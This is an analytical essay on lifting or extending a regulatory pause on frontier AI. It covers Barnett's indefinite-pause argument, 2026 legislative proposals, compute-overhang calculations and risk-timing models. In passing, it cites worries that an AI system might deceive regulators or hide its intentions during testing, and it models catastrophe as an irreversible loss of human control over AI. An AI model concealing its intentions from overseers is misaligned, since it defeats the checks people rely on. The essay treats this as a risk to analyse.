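# Lifting a regulatory pause on advanced AI development: incentives, extension and the path to a lasting ban

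## What a pause on AI development is, and why it might not end

A pause on AI development, or moratorium, is a rule that its makers present as temporary. It stops a defined activity, usually training AI systems above some size. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Most debate since then has been about whether to begin a pause. But a government that begins one will later have to choose between lifting it, extending it, and letting it become a ban. Matthew Barnett's September 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, appears to be the earliest full statement of that problem.

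As of December 2026, no government appears to have imposed a general pause on training frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The available evidence on whether and how such a pause would end is therefore indirect, and comes from formal models, the history of moratoria on other technologies, and a few short and partial stops in the AI industry during 2026.

### Pauses, slowdowns and bans

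People use "pause" for different measures. A slowdown keeps development legal but makes it take longer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Congress for one in November 2026. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026) reported that his proposal would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train future ones. A ban stops an activity with no plan to resume it. A de facto ban is harder to recognise because the stop may be temporary in law, or the activity may even be legal, but in practice nobody can go ahead or predict when that will change.

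Halting one activity can leave the rest of AI research running. In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the pretraining of a new model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress built at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

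Many proposals focus on training and measure it in compute, the processing power used to build or run an AI system. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

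Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. If that rate held for frontier systems, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about a sixteenth as many in three years, and would fall below a fixed threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill has the head of a new federal department adjust the threshold every year, which could account for algorithmic progress.

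A government can also restrict the use of trained models, or the inputs to training, without restricting training itself. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for its customers. DW dates the order to 12 June, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported its removal on 30 June. A government can also restrict the making or sale of advanced chips, or the building of data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to data-centre construction earlier in 2026.

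What a pause restricts affects what companies can build up before it ends. If it bars only the release of a model, a company can keep improving that model in private. If it bars only large training runs, companies can keep buying chips and refining their methods. This stock of unused compute and methods is called a compute overhang.

A company can pause on its own, a government can order a pause under an existing power or a new statute, and a group of states can agree on one by treaty. The more people must consent to a change, the harder it is to make. Political scientists call each person or body whose consent is required a "veto player". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), Wiblin counts the votes needed for an American AI law. A bill needs 60 of 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote, and then either the president's signature or the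 votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives to override his veto. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even a united party would need four Republican senators to pass a bill and eleven to override a veto.

### The debate of 2023

In the autumn after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited resources. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organisers found nobody to defend the letter's six-month pause itself, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably spend six months preparing their next large training run anyway. Hardware would also improve during the pause,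 so when it ended, developers would make in one leap the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. Any rival that had ignored the pause would have caught up by then.

The alternatives differed mainly in what would end them. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and end just before less careful rivals caught up, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of slightly under two years. Its supporters admitted that perhaps nobody would know either date. A "regulatory" pause would last until a government had set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines medicines. Those who thought an AI might deceive such an agency, or be dangerous even inside its test laboratory, wanted a total stop. *Pause For Thought* suggested that this might last a few decades at most before cheap hardware and better methods defeated it.

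### Barnett's argument

Barnett doubts that the people who start a pause would control its length. He sorts earlier moratoria into two classes. Some ended quickly: the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities), and a partial stop that the FDA placed on genetic screening in 2013. Others became legal bans with no end in sight. These include the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty codified in 1963, and many countries' moratoria on human cloning and on heritable changes to the human genome. He offers no rule for predicting which class a moratorium will join. Both outcomes have occurred, but a handful of chosen cases is not enough to estimate how often each does.

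He defines an indefinite pause as a set of legal restrictions that delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. The pause has no fixed, predictable expiry, but it need not last forever. By advanced AI he means systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per "subjective hour" of work.

He puts the chance that society will impose such restrictions at between 10% and 50%, a personal judgement not based on any calculation. This range covers every way the restrictions might come about, including a ban that was never called temporary, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a government would extend a short pause.

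Barnett sees roughly three ways to reach an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law from the start, out of a broad fear of AI like today's fear of human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and extend it, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a programme to close all its nuclear plants. Or they could regulate so strictly that the effect is the same. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, where building a new plant is technically legal but capacity has been essentially flat since 1990.

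Barnett thinks a temporary pause would be extended by default, partly because of the standard of proof for ending it. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law lets companies resume only when they can prove their systems safe, they need a method of proof, and Barnett doubts that one will exist within decades, let alone six months. A pause with that exit condition (the finding, date, vote or law that must come before it ends) would continue even if everyone involved had meant it to be short. He adds that other people may take over a pause for their own purposes, such as protecting jobs or keeping things as they are.

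His other reason is the compute overhang. The hardware and methods available for training keep improving during a pause, and developers can use all of those improvements at once when it ends, so capabilities might rise almost overnight. Officials foresee this resumption jump and fear it, so they either renew the pause or lift it very slowly, but the jump grows the longer they wait. On this account, each renewal makes a pause harder to end, even if nobody profits from keeping it.

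A pause would keep being extended only if the overhang kept growing, officials thought the jump more dangerous than further delay, and safety research failed to keep up with the growing jump. Whether the overhang grows depends on what the pause still allows. Barnett does not show that safety research would fall behind. He grants that a pause gives researchers time and says only that the benefits presumably diminish as the years pass. He calls the outcome "plausible" and is uncertain whether a brief pause would do good or harm. He concludes that a proposal for an indefinite pause is substantially worse than one for a brief pause and would probably do net harm, and he warns that campaigning for a pause in general terms could make an indefinite one more likely. He prefers compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems.

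### The replies

Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, disputed Barnett's argument in the essay that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state. He answered that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first, and that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause does not depend on its being indefinite. Barnett replied that he had been arguing against an indefinite pause, so the two disagreed less than it had seemed. Stein-Perlman's point implies that governments would end a pause once keeping it required measures they were unwilling to take. A pause may still outlast Barnett's ten-year mark before that happens.

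David Manheim, who had proposed the FDA-like agency, objected that Barnett was treating a pause as all or nothing. Under a moratorium, he argued, research could continue, and regulators could allow particular uses of AI that experts concluded were safe while forbidding the rest. Barnett answered that a moratorium ordinarily means not building the technology at all until it ends. They disagreed partly about the word, but also about substance. Manheim wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, and oversight of any system not rigorously proven safe to last "forever". He saw no problem with never fully lifting the restrictions, provided that the rules allowed safe systems.

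After their exchange, Manheim wrote in an essay that *Pause For Thought* quotes that Barnett had mostly convinced him restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was still not convinced that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. That seems right, but it assumes that people will come to agree. In Barnett's account, officials keep the pause because they still disagree about the danger, or because lifting it has become dangerous in itself.

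Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing, argued instead that as countries outside the pause caught up, politicians inside it would feel growing pressure to lift it as soon as possible, which would make a gradual exit difficult. She also expected the timing to become a culture-war issue almost unconnected with the state of safety research. Her forecast and Barnett's can both be reasonable because they concern different kinds of pause. Officials who fear the jump can keep waiting if the pause also binds their rivals, but if it doesn't, their rivals gain on them every month they wait.

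### Where things stood in December 2026

Three years later, the idea had spread from forum essays to bills and company announcements, but it had not become law. OpenAI had delayed some of its own work before Anthropic's six-week postponement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry needed to slow down. He also wanted the government to have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds.

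Lifland disagreed and called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators would then seek an international slowdown, for which he pointed to two published proposals, Plan A and Plan S. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, whatever the state of safety research at the time. Even then, he would proceed as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

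The Sanders–Casar bill is the most developed legislative text. Its pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Neither chamber has passed it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026) reported that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

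This pause ends when a particular event occurs rather than on a set date, so a slow appointment process or a dispute over the rules would prolong it without a vote to extend it. It also accompanies a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Barnett's advanced AI, which automates nearly all intellectual work, seems to fall within that definition. Lifting the pause would therefore let developers build systems only up to roughly the human level, and the long-term restriction would come from an explicit law, the first route Barnett listed.

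The data-centre bill sets a stricter condition for ending its moratorium. According to the bill's text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* (2026), the moratorium continues until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. If Congress does nothing, building stays illegal. A president who supported the moratorium could veto legislation to end it, and 41 senators could keep that legislation from coming to a vote.

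## Why capabilities could jump when a pause ends

Barnett's case for repeated extensions depends on whether a compute overhang would form and how large it would be. Zach Stein-Perlman set out the conditions in *Cruxes for overhang*, written in 2023 for AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop. He argued that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions are met. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way round it. Second, progress must then be able to catch up with where it would have been.

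### How an overhang builds up

If a pause only forbade training runs larger than the largest so far, work on bigger models would stop on the first day, but chip factories would keep filling their orders and builders would finish the data centres they had begun. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Sites already under construction when a two-year pause began would therefore open before it ended.

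Companies use the new chips to serve customers and run experiments below the limit. Their researchers also keep finding better methods and testing them on small models. These include cleaner training data and model designs that learn more from each operation. When the government lifts the rule, a company can move chips from its other work to a single large training run and apply everything its researchers have learned since its last large run.

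Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for how much of the delayed progress developers would recover after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years and capabilities don't jump. In the other, developers go straight to where they would have been without the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

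The economist Li Gan includes the mechanism in a formal model, where capabilities grow faster after the pause rather than jumping all at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows a laboratory from the point where its models automate software engineering to the point where they surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and quadrupling its research compute doubles its research speed. At full speed, with half its compute going to capabilities research, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second.

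A laboratory that waits a year before starting has four times as much compute, so it can follow the same 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still uses half, Gan's equations imply that it needs about 11 months, or about six and a half months after a two-year wait. In both cases it recovers roughly half the time it spent waiting. Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario, so these numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

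The same growth in compute would help a country that cheated on an international pause. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months if it starts after both have complied for two years.

### Calculating the jump

For a rough calculation, researchers can combine chips and methods in a single measure called "effective compute". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach some capability, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

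Let *g* be the factor by which usable compute grows in each year of the pause, and *a* the factor by which methods become more efficient. After a pause of *T* years, the first training run can have

(*g* × *a*)ᵀ

times the effective compute of the last permitted one. Now let *G* and *A* be the corresponding yearly factors in normal times. Every normal year multiplies effective compute by *G* × *A*, and logarithms count how many such multiplications fit into the accumulated growth:

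years of progress released at once = *T* × log(*g* × *a*) ÷ log(*G* × *A*)

Suppose that training compute normally grows by a factor of 5 a year and the efficiency of methods by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 15. During a two-year pause, usable compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency by 1.7, which multiplies effective compute by about 18 over the two years. The end of the pause therefore releases roughly 13 months of normal progress (log 18 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.07 years).

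The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that were the last run permitted before a pause, the first run afterward could use about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. With better methods, that run could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10²⁷ operations before the pause.

Developers in this example would still be about 11 months behind where they would have been without the pause. They would recover a little over half of the lost time, and that fraction is the same for a pause of any length as long as the growth rates hold. A longer pause therefore leads to both a larger jump and a longer net delay. Whether it also makes resumption more dangerous depends in part on what safety researchers do with the time.

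If methods stopped improving, two years of chip growth would still multiply effective compute by 6.25, equivalent to about eight months of normal progress. If chip investment collapsed and usable compute stayed flat while methods improved, the jump would shrink to about five months of progress.

### Newer estimates of the inputs

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year. Training compute has grown faster partly because developers also train for longer and run more chips in parallel. The growth in chip sales is therefore the better guide to how much computing power would accumulate during a pause.

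Estimates of progress in methods vary much more. Ho's best guess is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If he is right, effective compute normally grows around 50-fold a year rather than 15-fold.

The tenfold rate would probably not hold during a pause. Some of the measured gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reach but doesn't take anyone beyond the largest model, and during a pause nobody would be training a larger one to learn from. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for reaching capabilities that others have already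 reached, but the same problem affects that figure.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms improve by about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. This might be a lower bound because it leaves out better data, which companies could go on collecting and cleaning during a pause. The table uses 1.6 as a cautious figure and 10 as an extreme one.

| Two-year pause | Yearly growth in usable compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after two years | Normal progress released |
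|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative inputs (normal growth 15× a year)** | | | | |
| Chips and methods both improve | 2.5× | 1.7× | 18× | 13 months |
| Methods frozen | 2.5× | 1× | 6.25× | 8 months |
| Chip investment collapsed | 1× | 1.7× | 2.9× | 5 months |
| **Newer estimates (normal growth 50× a year)** | | | | |
| Methods improve slowly | 2.5× | 1.6× | 16× | 9 months |
| Methods improve at the full normal rate | 2.5× | 10× | 625× | 20 months |
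| Methods frozen | 2.5× | 1× | 6.25× | 6 months |
| Chip investment collapsed | 1× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 3 months |

The newer inputs shorten the jump in most cases because the same stock of chips equals fewer months of normal progress when that progress is faster. If improvement is slow during the pause, moving the normal rate of software progress from one end of Ho's range to the other changes the jump from 14 months to 6. The choice of compute measure matters less. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, and using that rate lengthens the nine-month jump to ten.

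All these results assume that a developer's share of the world's chips stays about the same. But according to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies used only part of the world's AI compute in 2025, so one of them might rent a much larger share for its first training run after a pause, if it could pay.

Methods pose a further difficulty because some work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of important innovations from the period on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest appeared only as models grew. Ho cites their finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient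 as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

Researchers working under a compute limit would see only the gain their ideas produce at small scale. The rest would appear in the first large run, making the jump bigger than their experiments suggested. But the limit would also keep researchers from checking which ideas work at scale, and many don't. A developer that combined two years of untested ideas in one large run might waste much of the compute. It isn't clear whether the hidden gains or the failed ideas would have the larger effect.

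### Overhang in other technologies

In late 2023, an AI Impacts study looked for overhangs in other technologies and found almost none. Its author checked several hundred graphs, mostly from a 135-entry database of costs and production volumes and from 21 case studies of sudden technical progress. He was looking for a steady trend interrupted by something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast growth because the technology's main input had improved in the meantime. He also considered products that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

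Land speed records are the closest example of a jump after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, with the Second World War, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car powered by a jet engine, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft, took the record. Drivers broke the record repeatedly over the next two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then surged, but they stalled because engineers had exhausted one design and needed to invent another, not because a restriction held back technology they already had.

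American Prohibition was a real ban that lasted from 1920 to 1933 and was then fully repealed. The author could not find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He also drew a comparison with nuclear power. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of lighter regulation hope to cut costs tenfold, to about their 1960s level. If the overhang theory held and the old trend had continued unseen, they should expect reactors to become a million times cheaper. He concluded that an AI overhang is plausible but that progress would more likely resume at its old speed or slower.

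The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of those technologies had a pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving. Only those few could have shown an overhang. The nuclear comparison also depends on what counts as catching up. One reader of the study replied that engineers had designed several better generations of reactor, but utilities mostly never built them. He expected that if governments relaxed the rules, growth would be slow while the industry replaced its lost workers and suppliers, and then speed up.

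Readers also suggested adding the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted warship construction, and its limits lapsed in 1936. By one reader's count, American aircraft-carrier strength grew about eightfold between the start of the Second World War and 1945. He argued that the treaty had held back ships but not aircraft, which had become far more effective by the time the navy needed carriers to launch them.

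Total tonnage figures for the great powers' navies showed something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other country. A specialist in naval history then convinced the study's author that the figures were unreliable, since they mixed warships with supply vessels and some seemed wrong by a factor of ten. The specialist also argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war and because carriers had only recently become useful enough to build in large numbers. Since the limits ended just before a world war, the effect of stored-up technology cannot be separated from that of wartime spending. The case does show how a technology outside a restriction can make the restricted one more powerful by the time the restriction ends.

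### What a pause would interrupt

AI progress depends partly on earlier AI progress, which a pause would interrupt. Stein-Perlman notes that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and generate data on how people use them. He thinks these effects speed up progress on balance, so a developer that went without them for two years would find it harder to catch up completely.

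The study of other technologies similarly suggests that investors and researchers who feared that a pause might become permanent would move to other fields. The money could return quickly once the pause ended, but the people would take longer.

How much of this would happen depends on what the pause allows. If companies can still sell access to existing models, they keep their revenue and user data, and mainly lose practice at building larger models and some of the excitement that attracts money and staff. A pause that also stopped the sale of AI services would damage developers' ability to catch up much more.

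### Whether the chips would keep coming

The dispute is largely about the elasticity of chip supply, meaning how strongly manufacturers change their output when expected demand changes. If they had fixed their production for the next twenty years, a long pause would end with an enormous stock of unused or underused chips, whereas if they cut production as soon as demand for training fell, the stock would be much smaller.

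The supply of AI chips can grow very quickly to meet demand. World AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and semiconductor factories can switch easily between designs. During a pause, factories could turn to other products and then switch back once it ended. The stock of AI chips would then be smaller at the end of the pause than if production had continued, but it could grow quickly in the following months.

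After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the investment firm Invesco argued in *Are we slowing down AI progress?* that a slowdown would threaten one of the two main sources of demand for chips, work to improve models, but that growing use of existing models would sustain the other. Its analysts expected the investment boom to continue. No real pause has tested this. OpenAI's two-week stop in August, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, covered only reinforcement learning for models intended for release and was far too short to change what factories make.

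Funding might fall before demand does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to use their savings or raise outside money, and lenders who expected a long pause might refuse to lend.

However, most of the overhang would remain if companies merely stopped increasing their spending, because chips bought before and during the pause would still be usable. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two thirds of the stock by the end of the year. Suppose companies then kept their spending at the 2025 level for two years, and a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, as it has on average since 2023. If no chips wore out, the stock would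 still grow to about 3.5 times its size. With the illustrative figures for methods and normal progress, the jump would be about ten months instead of thirteen. It would fall to five months only if companies stopped adding chips altogether.

Barnett's opponents are right that a pause would probably weaken demand for chips, but the overhang would be small only if purchases collapsed. A ban on large training runs alone seems unlikely to cause a collapse quickly, because buyers have already placed orders and customers would still be using existing models. A longer pause, or one that also halted data-centre construction, would be more likely to cause one.

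### When AI systems do the research

Every case so far assumes that methods improve no faster during a pause than in normal times. AI systems that do research could speed up that improvement. If a rule stopped only large training runs, companies could use existing models to develop better methods, with a supply of chips that grew every month.

With the illustrative inputs, the jump would exceed the length of the pause if efficiency grew more than 6-fold a year, since 2.5 × 6 equals the normal 15-fold growth. The first run after the pause would then put developers ahead of where they would have been without it. With Ho's estimate of normal software progress, the threshold would be 20-fold a year.

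AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A model from May 2025 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 another model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic also gave a group of AI agents an open problem in safety research and found that they did much better than two human researchers had done in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. All of these are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and none of them shows how fast methods as a whole improve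 each year.

Compute may limit what such systems can do. Ho leans against the view that automated research would make software progress explode, because so many past gains seem to have depended on larger training runs. Under a pause, automated researchers could produce ideas far faster than people, but would have no more opportunity than people to test them at the frontier. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software tasks that AI can complete and finds that halving the growth rate of compute for experiments and training would halve the growth rate of task length. The model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, so it can't be used to estimate how likely one is. Phil Trammell also argues, in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back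 even millions of virtual researchers.

Automation would also speed up research after the first run, because the new system would be a better researcher than those available during the pause and could start work on its successor at once. In Gan's model, research with the most capable system is ten times as fast as with the first one for the same compute. A jump of a year's normal progress could therefore be followed by growth well above the old trend.

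Lifland favours pausing AI research as well as training. A pause on both would leave less accumulated progress to release when it ends. To enforce it, regulators would have to tell research apart from the customer work that runs on the same chips.

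## Whether a longer pause makes resumption safer

By the time a pause comes up for review, safety researchers have had longer to work, so developers may be better able to control the next systems. But the compute overhang has also grown, so those systems may arrive faster. Even a regulator who cares only about the public interest has to judge which change matters more.

### The value of keeping the choice open

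In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why a decision-maker should hesitate before doing something irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of a natural area. If a government builds on the land this year, it can never preserve it, but if it waits, it can still build next year, when it may know more about what the land is worth. Economists call the value of being able to act on later knowledge "option value", and a plain comparison of average costs and benefits leaves it out.

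Suppose that lifting a pause has a 60% chance of going well, which would be worth 100 units to society, and a 40% chance of causing a permanent disaster, which would be a loss of 120. Lifting now is worth 12 on average (60 − 48), so a regulator who looked only at the average would lift the pause. But suppose waiting a year would reveal which outcome to expect and reduce the benefit to 90. The regulator could then lift the pause in the good case and keep it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 54 on average (60% of 90).

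If waiting a year brought no information, it would be worth only 6, and the regulator should lift the pause immediately. The regulator should also lift it immediately if mistakes could be corrected with little loss. For example, if officials could spot trouble early and reimpose the pause at a loss of 5, lifting now would be worth 58.

A government can reimpose a pause on AI, but it can't reverse a catastrophe or recall a dangerous model that has spread to other people's computers. It is less clear whether waiting brings useful information. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that until developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), safety researchers can study earlier models and develop theories, but they don't know which designs they will eventually have to make safe. He expects a burst of progress in safety research once they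 can examine the real system.

Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Such tests tend to expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the eight scenarios of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adding them moved the average launch date anywhere from two years earlier to almost two years later. The tests improved the expected outcome in every scenario, by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and weak.

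### When the jump grows faster than safety

Option value favours waiting because the choice is supposed to remain as good next year as it is now. A growing overhang can make it worse. Let *p*₀ be the probability that lifting the pause today would cause a catastrophe. Safety work lowers that risk at a yearly rate *s*, and the growing jump raises it at a yearly rate *k*. The risk of lifting after *T* years is then

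*p*₀ × e^((*k* − *s*)*T*)

With a starting risk of 10% and *s* = 0.3, a small change in *k* reverses the direction of the result.

| Length of pause | Risk on lifting if *k* = 0.1 | Risk on lifting if *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 2 years | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| 3 years | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 16.5% |

Now suppose that the regulator will lift the pause only if the risk is below 12%. If *k* is 0.4, lifting is acceptable at first, but the window closes when the risk reaches 12%:

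*T* = ln(0.12 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3) ≈ 1.8 years

At the first annual review, the risk is 11.1% and the regulator can still lift the pause. The risk is 12.2% at the second review and higher at every review after that, so the regulator never again has an acceptable time to lift the pause, even though nobody has voted for a ban.

If safety work outpaces the jump, the same formula implies that the risk from resuming keeps falling the longer the pause lasts. With a starting risk of 20% and *k* = 0.1, the regulator would have to wait about two and a half years for the risk to fall below 12%.

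A regulator who knew that *k* exceeded *s* would avoid the trap by lifting the pause at the first review or earlier. A regulator could fall into it by expecting safety research to speed up and finding out too late that it hasn't, or because the law forbids lifting the pause in time. What the regulator should do afterward depends on what the 12% represents. If it is the point at which society does better without the technology, a permanent ban is the right choice from then on, and the mistake was to wait. If it is only a rule of thumb, the regulator should ask whether lifting at 13.5% is still better than never lifting.

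### How far to trust the formula

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate. In the earlier example, a two-year pause released about 13 months of normal progress at once. On those figures, a jump of one year's progress roughly doubles the risk of catastrophe if *k* = 0.4 and raises it by about a fifth if *k* = 0.1, and either seems possible.

Safety research is also unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, once AGI exists, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 10% and *k* = 0.1, the risk falls to 6% after 16 months and then begins to rise, returning to 10% after almost ten years and passing 12% after twelve.

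A pause that begins before AGI exists would miss the fast phase altogether. Bostrom assumes that safety work in that earlier period reduces the risk by only 5% or 10% a year, whereas *s* = 0.3 means 26%. At his rates, the risk would stay level or rise even with the smaller value of *k*.

The jump need not grow steadily either. Its growth would slow if companies stopped buying chips and speed up if AI systems became much better at research. The formula also assumes that the regulator lifts the pause all at once. If the regulator instead raised the training limit gradually, and could enforce each new limit, developers could not use the entire overhang at once and *k* would be smaller.

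More fundamentally, the formula treats all the danger as occurring when the pause is lifted. People would still use existing models during the pause, and developers would build many more afterward, so whether a pause makes the world safer depends on the total danger both during and after it.

### How an overhang could reduce risk

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does count the whole period. It uses the laboratory described earlier, which at full speed would take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top experts. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and traces the danger to two sources. Simply keeping a model running creates "state hazard", which builds up month by month and is higher for more capable models. Moving to a stronger model creates "step hazard", which depends on how far capabilities advance. The monthly hazards add up to a total,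 *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

The AI Futures Project estimated a 75% probability of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed. Gan adopts this estimate, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Each of the two sources contributes half of that hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%. During the pause the laboratory holds its weakest and least dangerous model, so the extra year of exposure adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. Its compute quadruples over the same period, so after resuming it moves through each level of capability faster than it would have without the pause, at first about twice as fast and by the end about a third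 faster. It therefore spends less time with each of the dangerous later models, which lowers the total hazard by 0.201.

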